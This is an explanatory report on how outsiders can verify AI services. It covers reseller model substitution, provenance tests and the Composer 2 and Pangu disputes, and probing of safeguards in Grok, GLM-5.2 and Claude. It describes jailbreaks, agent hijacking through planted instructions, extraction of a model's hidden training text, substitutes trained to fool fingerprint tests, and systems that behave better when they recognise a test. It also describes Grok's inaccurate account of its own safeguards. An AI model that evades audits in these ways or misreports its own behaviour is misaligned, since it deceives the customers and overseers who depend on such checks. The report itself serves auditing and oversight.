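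Price didn't predict the loss of accuracy. The study covers three popular resellers between September and December 2025, so its 45.83% isn't an estimate for the whole market. Its findings still cast doubt on research that relied on such services. In one test of harmful requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness on Google's service and about 0.67 through the resellers, so a safety study using a reseller would have made Google's model look safer than it was.

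#### Cheaper checks against the official service

More recent tests need fewer or shorter answers. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and these patterns differ enough between models to serve as a fingerprint. The auditor compares the reseller's pattern of choices with the official service's on each question, then combines the results into one test.

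The researchers tried it on 16 open and closed models, substituting each model for every other, which made 240 pairs. They report high detection rates with five questions and 250 requests to the reseller. For the four models whose costs they estimated, an audit cost less than five US cents if the auditor already had the official answers.

Changing the settings sometimes made an unchanged model fail the test. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't tell a different model from an added search tool or a hidden instruction. A reseller could also learn to recognise the test's unusual questions and send them to the genuine model.

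*KBF* (2026) presents a test based on the limits of what each model knows. The test detected all 155 substitutions that the researchers considered economically worthwhile, and it rejected none of the 16 comparisons in which no model had been substituted. However, a sample this small can't rule out a false-positive rate as high as 17%.

For models that act through other software, *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model chooses instead of what it writes. This test distinguished the models in all 630 pairs tested. But none of these results shows how well a test would work against a substitute model built to evade it. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites research in which a weaker model, after further training, could imitate the fingerprint that an auditor was looking for.

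### When the official service is the one in doubt

These comparisons can show that a reseller's service differs from the developer's, but not that the developer's own service is as described. Outsiders have no independent copy of a closed model to compare with the developer's service.

Chauvin and colleagues note in their work on log probabilities that in 2024 researchers inferred some internal dimensions of closed models from interface outputs. According to Cai and colleagues, several major providers then removed or restricted the outputs the researchers had used. This protected commercial secrets but left auditors with less evidence.

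An outsider can still compare a service's current behavior with its past behavior. The 2025 study by Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour, the researchers sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities for the first word of the reply. They compared successive 24-hour periods and looked for shifts much larger than the endpoint's usual variation.

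They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. None occurred on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which they had watched for a combined 6.9 years. The other providers ranged from nine changes in a combined 4.1 years at Fireworks to none in 1.8 years at Hyperbolic. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37, even though their published weights stay the same.

When the researchers asked some of the providers about the changes, Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Some of the changes may not have mattered to customers. In one case the probabilities stayed the same while the text attached to them changed, which the researchers attributed to a superficial adjustment in how the software splits text.

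The method needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter supplied. In 2026 Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues published an alternative that needs only the output text. They look for prompts where two or more possible first words are almost exactly tied, so the model's first word varies even at its least random setting. Even a very small change to the weights can break the tie, and then one of the words stops appearing.

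They used this method to check 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public log confirmed one of these changes. On 29 January, the company had started redirecting requests for an old Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a newer one with 14 billion. Anyone who read the log could have known, but software that still requested the old model by name would have received the new one's answers.

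Answers can change even when the model stays the same, because the provider can alter its infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) calls this version drift. Terms of service allow providers to make these changes, which they announce, if at all, in documents they can edit at any time.

Such changes matter even when the contract allows them. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the system described in a company's compliance documents may no longer be the one its customers are using. An auditor can use monitoring to decide when to repeat the original tests, but not to establish that the service was running the advertised model when monitoring began.

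## Can outsiders show that one model was built from another?

A service can run exactly the model it advertises without its customers knowing where that model came from. Companies often start from an open-weight model and train it further, which many licences allow and which costs far less than training one from scratch. But a company that doesn't disclose the original model takes credit for someone else's work, and its customers can't tell whether the new model has inherited the original's flaws.

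### A label left in Composer 2

On 19 March 2026 Cursor, which sells an AI tool for programmers, launched its Composer 2 coding model. Its announcement called the model "frontier-level" but, as eWeek reported, named no outside model. Cursor attributed the improvement to continued pretraining, which means training an existing model further on a large body of text. A careful reader could have guessed from this that Composer 2 was built on an earlier model, but not which one.

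Within hours, a developer who posts as Fynn looked at the requests that Cursor's program was sending and saw a model identifier ending in "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast", according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Kimi K2.5 is Moonshot's open-weight model, and "rl" usually stands for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model, and it soon did the same for Composer 2.

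Cursor confirmed the connection the same day. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) quotes co-founder Aman Sanger as calling it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) later named Kimi K2.5 as the base and explained that the company chose it by comparing candidate models' knowledge of code and how well they ran.

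Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base. If so, Cursor used roughly three times as much computing for its own training as Moonshot used for the base. The Decoder gives the figure as a quarter of the pretraining, which would be a different split because it leaves out reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't check either version without both companies' training records.

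An outsider had identified the base model, but outsiders couldn't check whether Cursor had permission to use it and had to rely on what the companies chose to say. On 20 March Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a post reproduced by Willison (2026). The post said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*, from the personal blog deepakness, reports that several Moonshot employees had first posted that Cursor never approached them for a licence, and that those posts then disappeared.

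A leftover label settled the model's origin. BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* mentions one other clue, which is that Moonshot staff found Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, to be identical to Kimi's. That is weaker evidence, because a developer can reuse a published tokenizer with a new model. Labels can be wrong too, but Cursor had little reason to name its own model after somebody else's, and it then confirmed that Composer 2 was built from Kimi. If Cursor had renamed the model, outsiders would have had to infer its origin from its behaviour.

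### Comparing a suspect's answers with a possible parent's

Further training usually changes only some of a model's habits. The test in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, from February 2025, relies on this. The tester gives the suspect and the possible parent the same short, random pieces of text, avoiding any with an obvious next word, and counts how often both continue with the same token:

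similarity = prompts with the same next token ÷ all prompts

Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so no fixed score would prove descent. The tester therefore also measures how often the suspect agrees with control models known not to be its ancestors. The tester reports a match only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with each control. The threshold is stricter when there are more controls, to keep the risk of a match through sampling luck at 5% or less.

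Suppose a suspect model agrees with the possible parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 540. If the true agreement rates were equal, a gap that large in the parent's favor would occur by chance less than twice in 10,000 tests.

The researchers tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, the largest with 4 billion parameters. Between 90% and 95% of the matches it reported were correct (its precision), and it found 80% to 90% of the models that were derived from another (its recall). In the larger of the two collections they tested, 383 of 531 models were derived. Precision would be lower in a collection with a smaller share of derived models, as in the earlier base-rate example.

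The 5% limit covers only errors due to chance in the choice of prompts. A suspect model can really be closer to the possible parent than to any control without descending from it. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, showed this with two small models from the Pythia family. EleutherAI, a research group, had trained them separately on nearly the same texts, removing duplicates for one.

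The two Pythia models agreed on about 80% of prompts, while the unrelated controls agreed with the first model on 65% at most. A model that was built from the first agreed with it on only 77%. The statistics implied a chance of about one in 100,000 that the two Pythia models would agree so closely by luck, yet neither was built from the other. This was a hard case because the two shared much more training data than most developers' models do. A control trained on similar texts might have prevented the error, but an outsider who doesn't know what a suspect model was trained on would struggle to choose one.

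*Stemma*, a test published in July 2026, is designed to reduce coincidental agreement by choosing questions on which agreement would be surprising. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions divide all possible questions into regions, one for each option. At the boundary between two regions, a small change to the question would make the model switch its answer. Related models tend to share many of these boundaries.

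The tester keeps 40 of 3,000 exam questions. The source model must answer each one wrongly, choose the same wrong option when the options are reordered, and prefer that option by a clear margin. An unrelated model must seldom choose it. A teacher who suspects two pupils of copying looks at their shared mistakes for much the same reason.

In one comparison, a descendant of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B repeated that model's choice on 39 of the 40 selected questions, and an unrelated model did so on 10. With 40 questions picked at random, the figures were 32 and 21, which makes the descendant much harder to distinguish from the unrelated model.

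The researchers then tested 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related. With the threshold set so that 1% of unrelated pairs were wrongly flagged, Stemma found 87.8% of the related pairs, and the best of four earlier methods found 19.4%. Much of that gap came from formatting, because the testers had sent some models plain text and others text laid out as a chat. When every model received plain text, Stemma found 89.8% and the best competitor found 81.6%.

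The tester needs the source model's numerical scores for each possible next word, which anyone can get from an open-weight model, but needs only ordinary text answers from the suspect model. Stemma assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade it. The provider may know the general method, provided that it doesn't know which questions the tester will use and doesn't alter the model's answers to them. Since the questions came from a public exam set, a developer could train its model to answer that whole set differently. The researchers write that nobody should use a Stemma score as the only basis for an accusation.

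It isn't clear that either test would have identified Composer 2's parent. The models in the Stemma experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.5 has just over a trillion. Cursor also did an unusually large amount of additional training, and the provenance testers expected to miss real descendants after heavy training.

### Traces of the training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues designed a test that can distinguish a descendant from an independent model trained on the same texts. It depends on a habit of language models, which tend to remember recently seen training examples better than earlier ones. Later training blurs these traces without entirely removing them, much as old writing can show through on a reused parchment. The test works as follows:

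1. The parent's developer shuffles the training texts at random, as is common practice, and keeps a record of the order.
2. The tester draws a random sample of those texts and measures how probable each one is according to the suspect model.
3. The tester usually subtracts the same measurement from an unrelated model, because some texts are simply easier to predict than others.
4. The tester calculates whether texts from later in the parent's training tend to score higher.

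If the suspect has no connection with the parent's training run, the recorded order is no more related to the suspect than a random reshuffle would be. The correlation from the recorded order is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the correlations from reshuffled orders, so it lands in the top 1% exactly 1% of the time. The tester can therefore calculate an exact p-value, the chance of finding a correlation at least that strong if the two models are independent.

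This guarantee holds whatever the texts contain. Another developer could train on all the same documents, but would have no reason to shuffle them into the same order. The guarantee depends on the shuffling being random and the tester having the true record of it.

Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the test to more than 40 models derived from Pythia and from OLMo, another family with published training data. The p-value was at most one in 100 million in all but six cases. The correlations were tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the tester needs many texts to detect them. The researchers estimated that testing a commercial service would cost about $180 at the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-4.1 mini in May 2025.

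Three of the derived models showed little or no trace of their parents. All three were small and had become much worse than their parents at predicting text. This suggests that a developer can erase the evidence by training hard enough, but may damage the model in the process.

The test also showed that one Pythia model was mislabeled. According to its documentation, EleutherAI had trained it on the version of the data without duplicates. The model's memory showed no sign of that version's order but matched the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰. Many researchers had used this model to study how training works, presumably trusting the documentation.

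The main obstacle for outsiders is step 1, which requires the parent's training texts and their order in training. EleutherAI and the makers of OLMo published both, but most developers don't, because they fear copyright claims or want to protect a commercial advantage. An outsider would have needed Moonshot's records to test Composer 2 this way. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose only part of the order, such as the sequence of the Wikipedia articles. The outsider would still have to trust that the developer had disclosed the real sequence.

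The researchers also tried to trace text without querying the model that wrote it. One method needed several hundred thousand tokens of text, far more than a typical social media account produces. Another needed only a few hundred tokens, but required retraining several copies of the parent on reshuffled data. In small-scale experiments, it also stopped working after someone trained the parent further on as little as 1% of the original amount of data.

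### Comparing what is inside

Investigators who can look inside a model don't have to depend on its answers. ZEN, a tool developed at Georgia Tech, uses a snapshot of a running AI system's memory to recover the model's mathematical structure and the code that defines it. It then compares both with a database of known open-source models.

In tests on 21 models, ZEN traced every customised model to the right original, including some that differed from it by more than 83%. With so few models, a perfect score is still compatible with a true failure rate as high as 13%. The score also covers only models that had an open-source parent, so it gives little evidence of how often ZEN would assign a parent to a model that had none.

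To take a snapshot, an investigator needs access to the computer running the model. That might be possible for a camera or an application installed on a company's own machines. A customer who reaches a model over the internet doesn't have that access, so ZEN would not have helped Fynn.

Open-weight models are easier to examine, but people can still disagree about what the weights show, as happened with Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE. Huawei released the model on 30 June 2025, and four days later an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused the company of building it from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B.

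"MoE" stands for mixture of experts, a design in which a model uses only some of its parts for each word. HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had "upcycled" Alibaba's Qwen, an ordinary model, by converting it to this design and training it further. If the starting weights did come from Alibaba, it would be hard for Huawei to maintain its claim that this was the first large-scale model built entirely on its Ascend chips.

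#### The fingerprint

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) describes HonestAGI's method for comparing two models. Each layer of a language model contains four matrices, called Q, K, V and O, that help it relate the words in a text to one another. For each matrix, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the weights, which measures how spread out they are. This gave four lists for each model, with one number per layer. They rescaled every list to the same average and spread, then calculated the correlation between the two models' lists.

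The correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, averaging 0.927. Across twelve models, most correlations fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The researchers also checked models whose ancestry was known, including a Qwen model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller one and that still strongly resembled it.

Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied the accusation on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub, although an archived copy survived.

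#### Could unrelated models match?

The technical criticism was that the fingerprint might produce false positives. HonestAGI's *LLM Fingerprint* conceded that some models may overlap in their V and O matrices, but argued that Pangu and Qwen matched in too many places for coincidence, including in other components the group had examined. The concession matters because V and O gave the two highest correlations in the case against Huawei.

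The fingerprint's design is another reason for caution. It reduces each matrix, with its millions of weights, to a single number, so each comparison rests on a few dozen values. Those values also don't vary freely. To compare models with different numbers of layers, Yoon and colleagues assume that the values change smoothly from one layer to the next, and two smooth curves can correlate strongly just because both rise towards the last layer.

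HonestAGI's rescaling avoids the mistake behind the accusation against Upstage's Solar model, but it doesn't remove a shared upward or downward trend.

Yoon and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, which they attribute partly to shared training methods. If similar methods can produce 0.9, then a correlation of 0.927 is less remarkable than the usual range of 0.3 to 0.7 makes it seem. The known cases of upcycling show that the fingerprint can survive heavy modification. To estimate how often unrelated models match, the researchers would have needed to test many more unrelated models, preferably with the same number of layers and similar training methods.

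HonestAGI also cited a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the business news site TMTPost. This is a leftover label, like Composer 2's, but it shows who wrote some of the code, not where the weights came from. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reported that Huawei had acknowledged using other developers' open-source code. A developer could reuse Qwen's code and still train weights from scratch.

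The published fingerprint was a good reason to investigate Pangu further, but not enough to establish that Huawei had copied Qwen. In the Naver case, similar evidence came with an admission from the company.

More recent methods compare the weights in greater detail. Wang, Ma and colleagues build fingerprints from products of the attention matrices that stay the same when someone rearranges the model's internals. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes MDIR, a method that finds which weights in the two models correspond and calculates a p-value for the match. The two sides in the Pangu dispute disagreed about whether 0.927 was high, and a p-value would have given them something more definite to argue about.

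### Copied weights and copied answers

A developer can build on another model without taking any of its weights. It can start with random weights and train its own model on the other model's answers, a method called distillation. Those answers may come from a closed model that the developer can't download, and the provider's terms may forbid this use.

Comparing weights doesn't reveal distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. *Independence Tests for Language Models* treats two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if one was distilled from the other. A developer could therefore truthfully say that it had trained its model from scratch, and the model could pass a test of its weights, even if much of its ability came from a competitor's model.

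Tests of behaviour may detect a resemblance between two models, but its cause is hard to identify from the results. Stemma's benchmark counts distilled variants as relatives of their source, so a match wouldn't show whether a developer had copied the source's weights or trained on its answers. Two models may also resemble each other because both learned from the same public web pages, which now include a lot of text written by popular chatbots.

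A model calling itself by another model's name is also weak evidence that it was built from that model. *Some models don't identify with their official name* includes conversations in which Kimi K2.5 spoke as though it were Anthropic's Claude. Training on Claude's answers could cause this, but there are other explanations. Early models, for example, commonly called themselves ChatGPT because they had few other examples of an AI assistant.

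Accusations of distillation in 2026 have therefore relied on the accusers' own account records. A company that sells access to a model can see which accounts sent requests, how many they sent and what they asked. Millions of systematic questions from a group of linked accounts look very different from ordinary use. The input counts Anthropic reported in its dispute with Moonshot and DeepSeek are evidence of this kind, although that dispute also concerned passing off Claude's answers to users.

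Outsiders can't check such records, because they contain customers' conversations and publishing them could teach others how to avoid detection. The accuser also decides which accounts to count and how to link them to a competitor. Someone who opened accounts under false names or bought access through a reseller might have no connection with the accused company.

Even complete and accurate records would only show which answers left the accuser's servers. The company that received them might have used them to train a model, to compare its own product with a competitor's, or to serve its users. To find out which, an investigator would need that company's training data, which is usually as private as the accuser's account records.

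## What can probing reveal about a model's instructions and safeguards?

A model's lineage is a poor guide to what it will refuse, because its developer can add safeguards in later training or in the surrounding software. A company may claim only that a safeguard exists, or it may claim that the safeguard works when ordinary users make forbidden requests, or that it holds against people determined to bypass it.

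Outsiders can test a claim about how a system handles ordinary requests fairly well by sending many of them and counting how often it complies. They can refute a claim that a safeguard withstands determined misuse by getting past it, but they can't prove the claim. It is also hard to establish from outside whether a particular safeguard exists. A system that complies with everything may have a filter that doesn't work, and a system that refuses may be refusing for reasons unrelated to the safeguard its developer described.

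### Grok after the January restrictions

In late December 2025 Elon Musk announced that users of X, his social network, could edit posted pictures with Grok, a chatbot made by his company xAI. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), from a case described below, cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to depict children. On 9 January X limited the feature to paying users. On 14 January it announced technical measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

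The European non-profit AI Forensics had been collecting the account's images. Its *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that about half of those from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal attire, compared with less than 10% on 13 and 14 January. A new filter may not explain all of the fall, because the people making the requests had also changed. Verified users had made 22% of the images before the 9 January restriction and virtually all of them afterwards.

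For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested the chatbot more directly. They gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another in clothes and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carries the full report.

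The drop from 82% to 67% is weak evidence that Grok had improved, because chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten if nothing had changed. The comparison with other chatbots is much clearer. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every identical or near-identical request, so these were not requests that every chatbot would accept.

These results appear to conflict with a claim that lawyers for X and xAI made in a letter on 6 March. They wrote that strict safeguards had applied worldwide since at least 20 January to Grok's public account, the version of Grok built into X and the chatbot on Grok.com. Reuters obtained its 29 images a week after 20 January, so the claim could be true only if the reporters had used the standalone Grok app, which the letter didn't mention. The results don't contradict X's narrower announcement of 14 January, which mainly concerned the public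 account. Reuters found that this account was no longer producing images on the same scale.

The companies sent the letter to Offlimits, a Dutch foundation against online sexual abuse that was taking them to court. In it they "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok permitted intimate images of real people without their consent. Three days later, Offlimits used Grok to make a sexualised video from a photograph of a real person.

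On 26 March the Amsterdam court found that the video raised reasonable doubt about the safeguards. A single video could do this because the companies had denied that Grok could produce any. The court also pointed out that the companies had themselves argued that perfect compliance was technically impossible. It banned xAI from generating such images of people living in the Netherlands without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 a day up to €10 million.

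### Refusals that change overnight

The companies told the court that they had repeated Offlimits' prompts and that Grok had refused them. This points to a weakness of outside testing, since a developer can change a service overnight and make a published result out of date.

The court still had doubts after the companies repeated Offlimits' requests, with good reason. The companies had already received Offlimits' examples and could have blocked those particular requests. They reported repeating them only in the version of Grok built into X. Chatbots also answer partly at random, so a request that fails today may have worked yesterday even if the system hasn't changed.

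A dated test is still good evidence of what the system did on that date, so it can be used to check what the company claimed about the system at the time. If xAI had strengthened Grok on 10 March, its letter of 6 March would have been no more accurate.

Repeated tests can also show whether a service has changed when a company says it has, provided the testers use the same requests, account type and access method each time. Before the hearing, the companies' lawyers asked Offlimits for the account, the tool, the exact prompts, the dates and the results. Testers would do well to record all of these but withhold some prompts from the developer, in case it fixes only the ones it has seen.

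Evidence without dates is harder to use. Months after the restrictions, WIRED found dozens of non-consensual sexualised images and videos at public Grok.com links. But IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that the site hides when users made them. Some had appeared on X only days earlier, but they could have been made at any time before that.

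Official investigations can outlast several versions of the system they examine. The European Commission announced an investigation into Grok's role on X on 26 January 2026, and the outcome was still pending in December, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Anyone testing Grok by then would have been testing a different system, so the results from January and March can't be replaced. The Commission has ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Those documents could show which safeguards existed in January, which the outside tests could not.

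### Which layer refused?

When Grok didn't produce the image Reuters had asked for, the reporters often couldn't tell why. Only seven of the 24 unsuccessful requests drew a message calling the request inappropriate. In the other cases, Grok gave no reply, showed a generic error or returned a picture of a different, apparently artificial person. A generic error could as easily come from an overloaded server as from a filter.

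Several layers of a service can stop a request:

- The model may decline because its developer trained it to.
- Hidden instructions, which the developer adds to every conversation, may tell the model to decline.
- A separate filter may block the request before it reaches the model, or block the answer before it reaches the user.
- An account rule may deny the feature to some users, whatever they ask for.

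A model's refusal, a filter's block and an account restriction can look identical from outside, since a developer can word a filter's message as though the model had written it. Account restrictions are the easiest to recognise because the service often states them. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that users on X received a message from Grok that they needed a subscription to make images, while the standalone app still let anyone make them without one.

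The same request can have different results depending on who sends it and where. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested Grok through its app, its website and its account on X, using accounts representing teenagers aged 13 to 17. The app asked for the user's age at signup, but the website didn't check it. A tester who used only one of these routes would have learned little about the others.

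In their March letter, the lawyers mentioned "input filters" that reject certain classes of request. An outsider who sees Grok refuse a request can't confirm that these filters exist, let alone that one caused the refusal. If most refusals come from a filter on the chatbot's website, another company that builds a product on the same model may not get that protection.

### Testing a model without the service around it

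Running an open-weight model independently removes some of this uncertainty. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, does this with Chinese models. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights of a model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and ran them on its own servers. It added no filters, so any refusal came from the model itself.

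CAISI warns that the results may not hold for Z.ai's own service. It also tested the American models with their filters on, as the public receives them. The comparison is useful to someone choosing between Z.ai's model and the American ones as they would run them, but it doesn't show whether the American models themselves are better trained to refuse.

CAISI tried plain requests and jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards. It also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material, such as emails, that a model reads while working for someone else.

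| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious purpose | Refused most, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks |
| 10 longer tasks that involved developing attacks on software, without that framing | Never refused |
| Sensitive questions about biology | Answered more often than American models, but less often than other Chinese ones |
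| Public hijacking attacks | None succeeded |
| Hijacking attacks tailored to the model | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed American ones |

The longer cyber tasks suggest that GLM-5.2 was reacting mainly to the stated purpose of a request, and that its safeguards did little when nobody stated one. A tester who had used only the 30 requests would have concluded instead that the model was reluctant to help with cyberattacks.

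An earlier evaluation found a much weaker safeguard in a DeepSeek model, R1-0528. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reports that R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents built on leading American models.

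In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop or carry out attacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that had no active defenders. The missing refusals have some practical importance because the model could do part of what it agreed to do. The assessment does not compare Kimi K3's safeguards with those of American models, because the testers had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full abilities.

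CAISI is not a neutral party. The Commerce Secretary introduced its DeepSeek results by saying that "American AI dominates", and the government has told CAISI to assess what it calls adversary AI. CAISI keeps its sets of malicious requests private, so outsiders can't repeat those tests exactly, but anyone can download the same models and try other requests. CAISI also reported where GLM-5.2 did well, which it had little reason to do if it only wanted to make Chinese models look bad. CAISI (2026) committed to a set of benchmarks before evaluating DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it couldn't pick the least flattering ones afterwards, though that evaluation covered abilities and not safeguards.

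### How much a clean result allows

Even a perfect score on 30 requests would leave plenty of room for failure. Suppose a safeguard fails on a share *p* of requests, and a tester sends *n* independent requests of the same kind. The chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher failure rate would make a clean result less likely than that. Taking logarithms gives

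*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. After 300 trials and no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. After 30, it could be as high as about 10%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

The same reasoning applies to a safeguard that never worked in testing. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten longer tasks. The shortcut is too rough for so few trials, but by the exact formula, the model might still refuse up to 26% of similar tasks.

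Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on how many people use the system. If users sent Grok another 3 million requests for sexualised images and it refused 99% of them, it would still produce 30,000.

The bound holds only for the kinds of request that the tester sampled, as GLM-5.2's two cyber results show. The calculation treats each trial as a random draw from one large pool of requests, and *p* is the failure rate in that pool. Even the language of the requests can matter. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking for censorship in late 2025, the model's answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English. An English-only test would have badly underestimated the censorship in the model's Chinese answers, however many questions it included.

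The trials also have to be independent. If a tester sends 300 slight rewordings of one request, the model may handle them all the same way, and together they would provide little more evidence than a single trial. A system that recognises a test and behaves better during it would also make the bound misleading.

People determined to misuse a system look for the requests most likely to work and try again after each refusal. If a safeguard failed 1% of the time, independently on each try, even an unskilled attacker would have a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 attempts, and a skilled attacker would need fewer.

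Three hundred trials of ordinary requests without a failure are decent evidence about ordinary users but poor evidence about attackers. Testers can improve on them by searching for weaknesses themselves, as CAISI did with its tailored hijacking attacks. A failed search shows only that those testers didn't find a weakness with the time and methods they had. CAISI describes its results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models, because anyone with the weights can also remove a model's tendency to refuse.

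### A model's account of its own instructions

A chatbot can be wrong about what it can't do, so asking it does not replace testing. *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that on 20 January 2026 Grok refused a Euronews journalist's request for a sexual image and added that users could not "reliably generate" such images at the time. AI Forensics had just examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok, and the overwhelming majority of the content depicted nudity or sexual activity. Reuters obtained its 29 images the following week. Grok's statement was closer to what xAI had announced than to how Grok behaved.

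Sometimes a model reveals something true about its instructions. In late 2025 Richard Weiss, a user of Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.5, got it to produce a text of about 14,000 tokens that described Claude's intended character and values, which the model called a "soul overview". Weiss was suspicious at first because Claude models sometimes invent parts of their hidden instructions. He regenerated the response ten times, and the only difference was one missing parenthetical remark (Willison, 2025, *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*).

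The near-identical versions were evidence that the model had memorised the text during training, because a model that makes up a long text usually makes up a somewhat different one each time. The evidence would be weaker if the model had been set to answer with little randomness, since it would then repeat an invented text almost as closely. Even if the model had memorised the text, the repetition could not show that Anthropic had written it or used it to train the model's behaviour, because a model can also memorise false statements and text unrelated to that training.

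An outsider recovered the text without Anthropic's help, but everyone depended on the company to learn what it was. Amanda Askell, a philosopher on Anthropic's technical staff, confirmed that the text was "based on a real document" on which the company had trained Claude. She added that the extracted versions were not always completely accurate, though most were faithful. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, had seen the text earlier but waited for this confirmation before reporting it.

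In January 2026 Anthropic published a full version, which it calls a constitution. It has more than 35,000 tokens (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Askell had said that the company was still revising the document, so the extra length doesn't show that Weiss recovered only part of it, and readers can't use the published version to check the recovered one line by line.

Claude and Grok both made confident statements about themselves, and nothing in the wording showed which to believe. The statements differed in how likely each would have been if it were false. Grok could have given the same assurance whether or not its safeguards worked, perhaps because xAI had instructed it to or because it had found news reports about the restrictions. Claude would have been much less likely to repeat the same long, specific text if it had been improvising. Still, Claude's text was worth treating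 as a lead to check rather than as a finding.

A genuine document shows only what the developer wanted the model to do. The recovered text urged Claude to watch for instructions hidden in the material it reads, which hijacking attacks rely on. Willison suggested that this could help explain why Opus resisted such attacks better than other models, but noted that it was still vulnerable. Testers can measure how vulnerable it was without having read the text. They would also need to know whether the text applied to the model they were testing, because Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) notes that some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it.

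## Why can a system pass outside tests and still not be as described?

Testers can measure only how a system behaves during a test, and some systems behave differently at other times. For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official American emissions test, which is done in a laboratory with the car's wheels on rollers and a driver following a fixed pattern of speeds. On the road, the same cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, than the law allowed.

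The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars in ordinary driving. Engineers put portable instruments in the cars and drove them over several kinds of route. They reported in May 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta's emissions were 15 to 35 times the American limit, and a Volkswagen Passat's were 5 to 20 times the limit. Both cars met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally met it on the road too, except on a hilly route, so road driving alone didn't explain the Volkswagens' results.

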